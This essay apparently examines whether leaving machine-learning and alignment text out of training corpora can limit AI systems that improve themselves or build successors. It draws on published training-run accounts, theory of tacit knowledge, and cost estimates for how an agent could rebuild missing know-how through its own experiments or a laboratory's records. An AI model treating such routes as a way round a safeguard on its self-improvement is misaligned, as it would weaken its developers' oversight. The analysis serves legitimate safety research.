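# Written and Unwritten Training Know-How: What Restricting an AI System's Training Text Can Reach

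## Restricting a training corpus and the work of training a large model

A large language model gets most of what it knows from text. Its developers gather a training corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, which can run to trillions of words, and train the model to predict each next piece of it. Some people have proposed leaving chosen subjects out of the corpus so that the model knows less about them. One of those subjects is machine learning itself, the research on how to build and improve such models. But much of the craft of training large models may be unwritten, picked up by engineers as they run training jobs and watch them go wrong. If so, it is unclear what deleting text about the craft would achieve.

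### What restricting a corpus does

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the longer first stage, the model predicts the corpus's text token by token (a token is a word or part of one). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it consists of, to make its predictions slightly more accurate. Engineers monitor the prediction error, called the loss, as it falls over several weeks. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge during this stage. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something like an assistant or a coding tool. It uses example answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did.

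Corpus restriction means leaving chosen subject matter out of the training text. Developers usually do this by filtering the text before training starts, using a classifier or a word list to find the unwanted passages and then removing or masking them.

Restricting a training corpus is different from teaching a model to refuse. Refusal training happens late, usually in post-training, and changes the model's behaviour while leaving the knowledge in its parameters. A user can still get at that knowledge by finding a phrasing the model doesn't refuse, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can get at it by training them a little further. A model that was never trained on the material lacks that knowledge, but somebody can supply it later by pasting the missing papers into a prompt, giving the model a search engine, or training it on them.

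Machine-learning text is singled out because a system that knows how developers train models might help to improve itself or build its successor, and the successor might do the same with less human involvement. It is less clear whether machine learning suits this treatment. The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* makes a general case for such exclusions, and its examples include details of real cyberattacks. It argues that models need many examples to learn anything, so a filter that misses a moderate share of the text is still mostly effective, and that the excluded subjects are narrow enough that the model loses little else. The second point applies poorly to machine learning, which has no clear boundary with ordinary programming and statistics.

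### The 2023 proposal

An early version of the idea is Beren Millidge's *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, posted on his blog on 28 May 2023 and cross-posted to LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. His stated concern is what a model knows about itself and the people checking it, rather than self-improvement, but he wants to remove much the same text.

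Millidge's plan, which he calls a sledgehammer, would exclude from the training text LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the other main sites where people discuss alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). It would also exclude the machine-learning part of arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication. Ideally the companies able to build powerful systems would agree to do this together, but any one of them could do it alone. A developer who wants a model's help with alignment research could pretrain it without this material, check it for safety, and only then train it on what it had missed, while monitoring it closely.

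One commenter on the LessWrong version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, thought cutting whole sites was too crude to do much good and suggested having a language model search the corpus for a narrow set of topics. Millidge agreed that his own proposal was the broadest and crudest version that would work.

He guesses, without giving a count, that the forums and the machine-learning papers together hold about 80% of the offending material, which is text on alignment methods and on models' inner workings. The figure does not apply to training know-how, meaning everything a team must know to train a large model successfully. Much of that is in code repositories, software manuals and company blogs, which the plan does not cover.

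Millidge expects that dropping the forums would do little harm to general ability. He is less sure about the papers, but would accept the loss either way. Some later evidence supports him. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trains its open models, warns that adding arXiv papers to a corpus does not produce stronger models in practice and can make small ones worse, apparently because the papers are so specialised and narrow in style. This warning concerns arXiv as a whole and general ability, so it only partly answers the worry about dropping the papers.

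The most important objection here is that a filter will never catch everything, and that a sufficiently capable model could infer the rest. Millidge grants that this may be true. He replies that nobody knows yet, that he finds it very unlikely the deletion would have little or no effect, and that a measure that takes little effort and could bring a large benefit is worth taking even if it works imperfectly. That seems a fair argument for trying, but it provides almost no estimate of how much a model could work out for itself, and in 2023 there was little evidence on which to base one. None of the four objections he answers concerns knowledge that was missing from the text to begin with.

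### One training run, in order

Following a training run from start to finish can show what might be missing. In the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, claims that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The abstract advertises a talk on those decisions, so it may exaggerate. The playbook supports his claim with details from a month of work on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens using 384 GPUs, the processors used for training. This run is small by the standards of the leading laboratories, so some of the steps have to come from larger runs.

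Outsiders know these lessons only because some team chose to publish them. They are examples of knowledge that an ordinary paper leaves out but that can be written down. The playbook is a plain web page, so a filter aimed at alignment forums and arXiv would miss it.

**Small trial runs.** Before the month-long main run, the team tested its ideas on smaller runs. The standard trial tested one change by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The team ran over a hundred trials, which together with debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. A paper would report the winning design, perhaps with a table of comparisons, but a team learns which small results to believe by running the trials. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, while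 a change that helps still needs a longer trial.

**Choice of settings.** The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters. If it is far too high, the loss shoots up and never recovers; if it is too low, the run wastes compute. A paper would print the value used for SmolLM3, 0.0002. The team chose it over 0.0003, which did slightly better in trials, because they judged the gain too small to justify the added risk of instability over a long run.

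An optimizer is the algorithm that works out each update to the model. In 1-billion-parameter trials, two newer optimizers reached a lower loss than the standard one, AdamW. At 3 billion parameters, training with them became unstable more often, so the team returned to AdamW. It later found a bug in its own code that may have caused the instability, but never confirmed whether it had. A reader of the finished recipe could easily conclude that the team chose AdamW because it performed better.

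**Data mixture.** SmolLM3's first and longest stage used 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Papers often include shares like these, but they seldom show how badly the same shares can work for another model. Aryabumi and colleagues had recommended making a quarter of the mixture code, arguing that code improves reasoning in general. When Hugging Face tried this published recommendation, its scores on English tests dropped significantly. At 10%, code neither raised nor lowered those scores, and the team kept it because it wanted a model that could program.

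A paper would give the number of GPUs used in a training run and perhaps the speed, but not the debugging that followed SmolLM3's launch. Within hours, training slowed sharply. The 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled the shared storage, which began evicting files the run still needed. The team copied the data onto each machine's own disks and kept a spare machine loaded and ready. The slowdowns continued, and they appeared on any single machine the team tested, which pointed to software. The component that feeds text to the model was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so short trials had not shown the problem. The team swapped in an older component, but then the loss looked noisy. Someone remembered a shuffling bug from years before, and the cause turned out to be similar. The replacement read each document straight through, so one long, poor file of code could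 fill an entire batch.

A **loss spike** is a sudden, sharp rise in an otherwise steady loss curve. Papers tend to report whether the final run had any. The abstract of *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that all three models finished training with zero spikes. The body of the report says that early runs of the largest model were unstable in the part that routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and that the team redesigned how it balances the load between them.

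Marin, an open project begun at Stanford University, gives a better sense of what living through spikes is like in the retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model. Spikes appeared far more often than in the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter run. Outsiders following the run gave conflicting advice. Some said it was doomed, some hedged, and some thought the curve looked acceptable. The team capped the size of the updates in one way and then another, then skipped the worst updates, but by step 80,000 these measures could not hold the spikes back. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal records helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimizer also failed. The spikes finally vanished when the team changed the architecture mid-run by adding QK-Norm, a component that keeps certain internal values in range.

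The remedy, QK-Norm, was already in the literature, and other laboratories had reported that it helped with this problem. The Marin team knew about it but left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had both been stable without it. The team had no way to tell that this particular run would need it.

Experience from one run can also be a misleading guide to the next. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a share of only 43% to 67% for six later runs that held the learning rate at its peak. The cause may also be the data rather than settings or architecture. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to stretches of data with hardly any variety, such as a single repeated token.

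**Hardware faults.** Published figures on hardware faults are usually counts of interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teams learn to worry more about machines that keep running but return bad results, because these faults are harder to notice. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes nodes that fail this way. Unless something catches the invalid numbers, they spread into the model and into the saved copies a team would restart from. The team on that project checked every processor's output for invalid values and removed the faulty node.

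Some faults are rarer and harder to locate. In a talk about training GPT-4.5, excerpted on the web page *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff recalled a crash that occurred once every hundred or thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss", but they kept trying to track it down as a matter of discipline. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* mentions a fault in a routine that adds numbers, which silently produced wrong results and took a great deal of work to isolate.

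**Deciding whether to restart.** After about 1 trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3's loss was still falling, but its test scores were rising too slowly. The team compared it with saved copies of its previous model, which had done better at the same point in training at little more than half the size. Hugging Face had already tested almost everything else, so the team suspected the code that splits the model across GPUs. That code started both halves of the model from the same random seed, so their initial values were correlated. The fix took a few lines. The team discarded the training on the first trillion tokens and restarted, reasoning that it would otherwise end up with roughly its old model at nearly twice the cost.

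A paper would correctly say that the model trained on 11 trillion tokens. Marin made the opposite choice, keeping its first 2.7 trillion tokens of training and modifying the model instead. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that a single researcher kept the run going for most of that summer. Much of this work leaves no trace in the finished model. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, 69% of the spike episodes happened on stretches of training that the team later discarded. Alarm is also an unreliable guide, since the OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT-4.5* estimated that things that looked really bad turned out fine about half the time.

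**Post-training.** Official documents can be very brief about this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as trained with unspecified "new supervision techniques", supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. The methods may not be the hard part. The episode description for Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), a podcast interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, attributes the real innovation to data quality, the efficient use of tokens and "signal trust". "Signal trust" presumably means knowing whether a higher reward reflects a better answer or a flaw in the scoring that the model has found.

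## Four kinds of training know-how

Training know-how can be sorted into four kinds by asking who can get hold of the text that records it and, where no text exists, whether the person with the skill could write it down. This gives a better idea of what a corpus filter could remove than sorting know-how into written and unwritten. A closed laboratory's configuration files are written down, but no outsider can read them. During the SmolLM3 run, somebody at Hugging Face remembered an old shuffling bug, which helped the team explain a noisy loss curve. That lesson was unwritten until the company published the story, though the person who knew it could have explained it in a couple of sentences.

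| Kind | Who holds it | How it passes on | Can corpus restriction touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text: papers, open code, published logs | Anyone who can read it | Reading and copying | Yes, as far as the filter finds it |
| Private records: internal code, configuration files, run logs, messages | The laboratory that made them | Access to the laboratory's systems, or a leak | Only in models trained by someone who has the records |
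| Statable practice: what people could explain but have not written down | The engineers who do the work | Conversation and watching colleagues | No, until somebody writes it down |
| Tacit knowledge: what its holder cannot fully put into words | Skilled individuals, and perhaps whole teams | Long practice, usually beside someone skilled | Not directly, though a model might form something similar from text |

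Unwritten practice consists of statable practice and tacit knowledge. The practical layer is everything that is not in public text, which means private records and unwritten practice.

A developer who trains on public web pages has no private records to filter out. The laboratory that owns the records can choose whether to train its own model on them, and it could also give them to a model after training. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, describes a case of the latter at Yahoo, where agents working on the company's software lacked its internal conventions. An agent would guess, a user would correct it, and the same would happen with the next convention. Bakal argues that no amount of extra pretraining on public text can supply these conventions. Yahoo instead wrote 87 packages of instructions for agents to read as they worked, and 67 engineers who answered an anonymous survey reported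 saving an average of 2.6 hours a week each. The case concerns ordinary business software, and the evidence is the company's own survey. But a laboratory could do the same with its training records, even if the training corpus were restricted.

### Polanyi, Collins and the economists

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) go through his examples in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a paper centered on their own design for computer memory. A person can recognize a familiar face among a million without being able to say how. A witness can assemble a likeness from the police's stock of drawn noses and hairlines, but only by matching each drawing against a face she remembers. A pianist falters if he starts to focus on his fingers. Polanyi held that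 such an art passes from master to apprentice by example, because nobody can specify it in detail.

Polanyi also held that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit understanding. A published learning rate, for instance, is of limited use to a reader who can't tell when to change it. If he is right, most training work draws on several of the four kinds at once, and the table is better for sorting pieces of know-how than whole tasks.

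Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought the idea needed breaking up. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes his complaint that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides it into three types:

- **Relational tacit knowledge** is what people could describe if somebody made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's summary of his 2010 book. Commoncog, a blog, adds that people may leave it unsaid because they don't know how to explain it or because they don't want to.
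- **Somatic tacit knowledge** belongs to the body, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group.

Collins uses "tacit" more broadly than the table does. His relational type includes trade secrets, which a laboratory may hold as private records, and habits that an engineer could describe if asked. Neither is tacit in the narrower sense of being impossible to state fully. Somatic knowledge hardly matters here, because training a model takes little bodily skill. The collective type could matter most, and he thinks it is the hardest to make explicit. Chuma and colleagues summarize his view as saying that relational knowledge can become explicit and a machine can reproduce somatic skill, but collective knowledge will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

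Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins's evidence for collective knowledge shows only that people interact, and that Collins mistakes this interaction for knowledge held by a group. If Turner is right, the skill of a good training team is spread among its members, and a rival could acquire it by hiring enough of them, though on Collins's view some of it might be lost when they changed employers.

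Economists have objected that much of this knowledge is not really tacit. The position usually associated with Cowan, David and Foray's *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) is that people could write down much of what they call tacit, but that doing so costs more than it returns. This seems plausible for model training. Senior engineers are busy, notes on one cluster's faults go out of date when the laboratory replaces the cluster, and a company has little reason to explain its methods to rivals. If recording this knowledge cost less, or if a laboratory wanted notes for its own agents to work from, engineers would write more of it down.

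Collins would call most of this relational and would agree that people could describe it with some effort. The disagreement is over how much they still couldn't describe. The argument from cost can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much an engineer would be unable to explain even with good pay and a free month.

### Five examples that are hard to sort

A published learning-rate schedule, the plan for raising and lowering the learning rate over a run, is public text, but the reason for choosing it often isn't published. Hugging Face explained its choice of learning rate, but a paper that printed only the number would leave the reasoning in a chat log or in somebody's head. A filter could remove the schedule from a corpus, but a team with enough compute could still find a workable one by trying several.

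A configuration file in a private repository is a private record, but engineers' messages about the training run are harder to classify. If two engineers argue in a chat channel about whether to skip a bad stretch of data, the laboratory has a searchable record of the argument. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) treats email and texting between people who know each other face to face as a continuation of conversation, and so would group the argument with the talk through which experts pass on tacit knowledge. Private record is the more useful label for judging corpus restriction, because the laboratory could train a model on the channel, though the messages may mean little to a reader who didn't see the run.

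A habit that nobody thought worth recording is statable practice, since people can describe it if someone asks. An engineer might always keep a spare machine loaded, as Hugging Face's team learned to do, and never mention it until a newcomer does otherwise. People can also follow a habit without knowing why it works, as could happen among the laser builders Collins studied. They can then state the habit but not the reason, and a reader who learns only the habit won't know when to drop it.

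The sense that a loss curve looks wrong is the best candidate for tacit knowledge, since it resembles recognising a face, but how much knowledge it contains is less clear. Outsiders disagreed about Marin's unstable run, and OpenAI staff estimated from memory that about half of their own alarms were false. An alarm that is right half the time can still be useful, but that rate makes engineers' judgement of loss curves look less reliable than face recognition.

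Engineers can also put part of this sense into words. The SmolLM3 team backed up its suspicion by comparing test scores with those of its previous model, a procedure anyone could write down. Because the curve is a series of numbers in a log, a program might learn to flag bad curves from labelled examples even if no engineer could give it a rule. The engineer's skill would still be tacit, although a machine had reproduced it.

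Judging which small-scale results will hold at large scale is the most disputable case. Some of this know-how is already in public text, such as Hugging Face's rule of thumb for when to trust a small trial. Some may be tacit, and some may be collective in Collins's sense, such as knowing whose published comparisons tend to hold up.

Some of this know-how may not be known to anyone yet. Marin's earlier runs had given its team no sign that the 32-billion-parameter model would need QK-Norm. An experienced engineer might have added the component as a precaution, but only the run itself showed that it was necessary. Part of what looks like unwritten expertise at a leading laboratory may be the results of experiments that few others can afford. If nobody has run an experiment, engineers don't know its result and a model can't have learned it from its training text, whether or not the developer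 restricted that text.

### Whether a language model can hold tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a language model can have tacit knowledge, using a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies. On Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule as a readable statement but has an internal structure that matches the rule and causes its behaviour. A system that merely behaves as if it followed the rule doesn't meet this definition.

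Davies sets three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences do. Inputs with a similar meaning must share a property that the system can recognise. A common internal mechanism must handle those inputs. Suppose a network completes a dozen differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It might have memorised twelve separate answers, or one component might produce them all. An experimenter can tell which by altering the component. If it is shared, all twelve answers should change, while answers about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same.

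Davies thought neural networks fail the condition about a shared property, because they represent a word differently in each context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding would relax the condition, because she thinks it is enough for similar phrases to have similar representations, as they do in current language models.

She relies on a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues for the common mechanism. They corrupted the internal activity of an early model called GPT-J until it answered wrongly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then edited single facts in those layers, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model mostly gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about unrelated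 facts mostly stayed the same.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over, and some disturbed other facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the tracing method may not reliably find the mechanism. Budding also leaves open whether what Davies describes counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

Her conclusion is narrower than the word "tacit" suggests. Her main examples are facts that anyone can look up and that a model can output when prompted, so they aren't tacit by Polanyi's test. If she is right, a model stores written facts in a form that nobody can read directly. That wouldn't show that a model has skills engineers can't explain.

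Budding does, however, point to fairly robust evidence that models learn grammatical rules from text, and speakers follow such rules without being able to state them. So a model evidently doesn't need to read a rule to learn it. A model that had read thousands of published training logs might similarly learn how a failing run tends to continue, even if no log explained the pattern. Budding doesn't claim this, but if it happens, restricting the corpus can indirectly limit some tacit knowledge, since removing the logs would remove the examples the model could learn the pattern from.

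*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the looser claim that models can hold hard-to-articulate experiential knowledge and that they can help put implicit ideas into words. In the second case, a model would be helping people write down their own practice.

Collins and Thorne are concerned with the collective type. Their main example comes from Collins's research among gravitational-wave physicists. He sent a small group of them a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detector design. One physicist called it "professionally done", but the group chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised it as a typical anti-relativity paper, of a kind the field had long since stopped arguing about. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements through apprenticeship and mostly spoken discussion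 inside small closed groups. Language models have only the written part of that discussion. A training engineer makes a similar judgement when deciding which of this month's new optimizers to try.

Collins and Thorne write that models "currently" lack access to this talk, and they grant that the potential is there. They imagine placing a model among physicists to pick up the field as Collins did over 45 years, though they think it would still lack the general training in physics that the others had first. They worry that if models were fed speech, nobody would control whose speech went in, whereas expert groups limit who belongs. An AI laboratory already limits who belongs, so recording its own meetings would address part of that worry. Collins and Thorne also allow that a model might arrive at similar judgements from written sources alone, although they doubt physicists would be comfortable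 relying on those judgements.

Collins and Thorne's experiment is weaker than their argument. It uses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning a car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and put it to 20 models in late April 2025. Every model's answer was to switch, and none took into account that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten of the human answers they kept did. The comparison is small, it tests everyday sense rather than expert judgement, and the models are now well over a year old. Collins and Thorne also predict that later models will get the puzzle right once people have written about it, which makes it hard to count a later success against their argument.

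*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) comes closer to expert work. Its authors asked language models a question about gravitational-wave detection and got mostly bland answers, along with some bizarre suggestions. They blame the lack of a worldview that comes from working with the experiment, such as understanding that a large detector can't be turned to face another way. But that fact can be stated in half a sentence, so what the models lacked in this instance looks more like statable practice than tacit knowledge, and a line in the prompt might have supplied it.

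Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely about procedure that only time and resources limit progress. They expect machines to contribute there, and give molecular biology as an example. Training large models fits the description in part, because a trial run gives a loss and a set of test scores that everybody can read. It fits less well when experts disagree about what a spike means, as they did over Marin's run.

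A clear test may also let a machine build a skill without an apprenticeship. Polanyi argued that nobody could search for a solution without some tacit sense of what it would be like. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, replied in 1976 that a way to generate candidates and a test for recognising a good one are enough. Chuma and colleagues think later systems support only half of Simon's position. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go from expert games and from playing itself, had a generator and an exact test. Simon also expected the search to follow rules of thumb that people could state, but AlphaGo's search was guided by learned valuations that nobody can put into words.

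AlphaGo could play vast numbers of games, but an agent would gain experience of training much more slowly, because even a small training trial can take more than a day and few teams can repeat a full-scale run. Still, any skill the agent gained from its own trials would not depend on anyone having written about it, so filtering its training text would not remove that source of skill.

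## The argument from unwritten practice and its two conclusions

A filter can only delete text, and a good deal of training know-how has never been text that outsiders could read. It is tempting to go straight from there to the view that restricting a corpus achieves very little. Writing out the premises shows what else that view needs:

1. Training know-how has a written part and an unwritten part.
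2. Corpus restriction removes only written material.
3. The unwritten part never enters the corpus.
4. The unwritten part is what makes a system dangerous.

"Dangerous" here means able to build or improve AI systems with little human help. The first conclusion, that restriction is nearly pointless, follows from premises 2 and 4, because restriction removes something other than the dangerous part. The second conclusion, that models already lack the dangerous part, follows from premises 3 and 4, because models learn from the corpus and that part was never in it.

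The fairest way to read the argument is to count the whole practical layer as unwritten, including private records. On this reading, premise 3 fails for a laboratory that trains a model on its own records.

### How far the first three premises hold

Premise 1 is hardly in doubt. Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023) wrote in *PriorBand* that manual experimentation was still the most common way to choose hyperparameters, the settings a team fixes for a run, such as the learning rate. Researchers relied on intuition, domain knowledge and preliminary trials that took little compute. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) found in *u-μP* that researchers seemed to use precedent and intuition even to choose which settings to search over.

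But the two parts are less separate than the premise suggests. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) lists the literature among the sources of this intuition, alongside experience with similar models and repeated experiments. Researchers often start from the settings in the paper that introduced an architecture, so an engineer's feel for a good learning rate may come partly from papers they have read.

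Premise 2 is true almost by definition, although a filter can limit unwritten skill indirectly if a model would have built that skill from the deleted text. Premise 3 holds for a given lesson only until someone publishes it, as Hugging Face did with its shuffling bug. The second conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that a model can get know-how only from its corpus. An agent might instead learn from its own experiments or from records that a laboratory gives it.

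### Why both conclusions depend on premise 4

The two conclusions, that a safeguard doesn't work and that there is nothing yet to guard against, are compatible. If a model already lacks the dangerous part of the know-how, a filter can't remove anything that matters, so restriction is redundant, but only while that part stays absent. A developer settles the corpus before training, and people may go on using the finished model for a long time, with tools and records that nobody had in mind when the filter ran.

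Premise 4 can be read weakly or strongly, and the reading determines what follows if a model acquires the practice. On the weak reading, a system needs the practice to be dangerous but may need the written part as well. On the strong reading, the practice is enough by itself to make a system dangerous, and the written part adds nothing.

The weak reading is enough to show that models currently lack the dangerous part and that restriction is currently redundant. But on that reading, restriction would start to matter once a model had the practice, because the text would be the remaining ingredient, and a developer who had filtered it out earlier would have kept it from the model. The conclusion that restriction is permanently pointless requires the strong reading.

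The weak reading seems much more plausible. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, treats written instructions and tacit knowledge as interdependent. Even the Marin team, with all its practical skill, took its successful remedy from the literature.

If premise 4 is false, both conclusions fail. Suppose public text alone is enough to make a capable system dangerous. Then training on public text already exposes a model to everything it needs, so the second conclusion is wrong. The first is also wrong, because the filter deletes the material that matters. Restriction is most useful in this case, so someone can accept premises 1 to 3 and still favour it.

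### If a model cannot acquire the practice

Suppose dangerous training work does take practice, and a model has no way of getting that practice. Collins and Thorne's doubts about models and closed expert groups are one reason to believe this.

Restriction would then add nothing to safety, and the developer would lose whatever useful knowledge the filter removed. Restriction could still protect a developer who has misjudged the situation. A developer who later discovers that models can acquire the practice can't filter text that a model has already read, and would have to train a new model or try to make the old one forget.

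Human organisations have not stayed in this position for long. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model than OpenAI's GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. Meta was the first to succeed in explicitly replicating GPT-3, which took 23 months. These dates fit the idea that reading a paper isn't enough, but computing power, money and interest also affect how soon a company tries, and we can't separate those causes using the dates alone. The dates also show that a newcomer could acquire the missing practice. Meta's engineers could run their own training jobs, and so can an agent with enough GPUs.

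### If a model can learn by experiment

If an agent can pick up practice by running training jobs, as current agents do to some extent, text may still help it learn with fewer resources. Restricting the text would then multiply the resources the agent needs, by a factor that depends on how many experiments the text would have saved.

Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied such savings in automated searches. Their method gives every candidate combination of settings a short training run, drops the worse half, and trains the rest for longer, repeating until one is left. Prior knowledge supplies an initial estimate of how good each candidate is, and the search can stop early once these estimates and the results together are convincing. In proof-of-concept experiments, good prior knowledge cut the budget by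 up to 80%, so a searcher without it would need up to five times as much.

They also proved that misleading prior knowledge makes the search no worse than having none would, because the method then falls back on an ordinary search. So if a leaky filter happened to leave only bad advice in the corpus, a search using this method would be no slower than if the filter had removed all the advice.

Agents built on language models may depend on text more heavily than these search programs do. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, had models write small GPU programs, test them and revise them over up to five rounds. The number of correct programs generally rose with each round in CUDA, a widely used language for such programs, but fell in TVM IR, a much rarer one, even though the researchers had supplied guidance on its syntax. They conclude that performance depended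 more on what the models had learned in training than on feedback.

If the same is true of machine learning, an agent that had read nothing about it might run trials and fail to learn from them, and restriction would have a larger effect than a modest multiplier. The comparison is imperfect because the two languages differ in more than rarity. Also, even an agent that learns poorly from feedback could run a conventional search program. When the researchers asked for programs to handle unusual input sizes, conventional search beat the language model on about 70% of them.

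### An illustration with five settings

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to choose five settings for a training run, each with ten candidate values. Published text would let it narrow each setting to two values. Each trial takes 8 GPU-hours.

The savings depend on whether the settings interact. An agent can tune independent settings one at a time, but if they interact, it has to try every combination to be certain of finding the best one. The learning rate and the initial size of the model's parameters interact, for example. Blake and colleagues explain that the relative size of each update depends on the ratio between them, so the best value of one changes with the other.

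| | Settings interact | Settings are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without the text | 10⁵ = 100,000 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Trials with the text | 2⁵ = 32 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Cost without the text | 800,000 GPU-hours | 400 GPU-hours |
| Cost with the text | 256 GPU-hours | 80 GPU-hours |
| Multiplier from removing the text | 3,125 | 5 |

In both columns, the text cuts the candidates for each setting to a fifth. The five reductions multiply together when the settings interact, but not when they are independent. Neither multiplier depends on the resources a trial takes.

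3,125 is best treated as a ceiling, because nobody searches by trying every combination. According to Blake and colleagues, the number of runs in a random search over interacting settings is usually in the low hundreds. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 settings of a language model with about 50 million parameters, using five-minute trials. Ten values for each setting would have made 100 trillion combinations, yet the searches stopped making meaningful progress after about 300 trials. The best conventional search program, which had no knowledge of language models, narrowly beat every agent that relied on a language model alone, and a hybrid of conventional search and a language model did best.

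A search of 300 trials would bring the multiplier down from 3,125 to about 9, and a good search method would also need fewer than 32 trials with the text. But the researchers in that experiment had set the range for each value by hand, using some domain knowledge, and the search began from a recipe that already worked. An agent that had lost the relevant text might not know which settings to vary or what range to try.

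How much text narrows a search varies by setting. The team for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reviewed public reports on other models and found only one with an explicit formula for the best learning rate. After a rough correction for a difference in training schedule, the formula gave 0.00032, while the team's own experiments gave 0.00051. Someone using the formula would have started well within a factor of two of the team's value but would still have needed experiments to reach it. The team's result also depended strongly on which data it used to measure the loss.

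Readers can also learn from text how to stop settings from interacting. Blake and colleagues redesigned the way a model scales its internal values so that teams could tune the settings separately, and found that tuning the learning rate alone came close to the best result. In the illustration, an agent using such a scheme would need 10 trials, while one that tried every combination without it would need 100,000.

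These multipliers concern the experiments that a finished model would run to make up for what it hadn't read. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a 7,000-fold slowdown for models trained with medical text filtered out, but that figure concerns the computing power that goes into training them.

### Faults that appear only in full-size runs

The illustration assumes that small trials reliably predict the main run, and teams do rely on them. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to find the best settings for several small models, fit a curve of how they change with model size and amount of data, and extend the curve to the large model. Another approach aims to keep the best settings the same at every size. Blake and colleagues found that in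 a standard training setup the best settings still drifted as models grew, until they added two stability fixes.

Some faults don't show up in small trials, and the agent needs a full-size run to find them. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. Suppose the five settings in the illustration are for a run of that size. The agent has to do the main run whether or not it has read the text, so counting that run changes the comparison. With independent settings, removing the text raises the project's total compute from 276,560 to 276,880 GPU-hours, about a tenth of one percent. With interacting settings and an exhaustive search, the project takes about 3.9 times as much compute, instead of 3,125 times.

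Now suppose a fault that no small trial revealed can ruin the main run and force a restart. If public text contains a warning and a remedy, only the agent without the text wastes a run. With independent settings, its project then costs twice as much as the other agent's, so the warning saves far more than all the help with choosing settings. If nobody published a warning, both agents waste a run, and removing the text again makes almost no difference.

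Marin's experience falls between these two, since having the text shortened the repair without preventing the fault.

Publication can also let an agent learn a lesson from large training runs with little compute. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) examines two kinds of instability that teams had met in large models but not in small ones with the same settings. It reports that raising the learning rate reproduced both in small models, and that the remedies used on large models worked there too. An agent that has read the paper can look for these faults in small trials. Without it, an agent might discover them only after using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, which somebody would first have to provide.

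### If a model can work out the missing text

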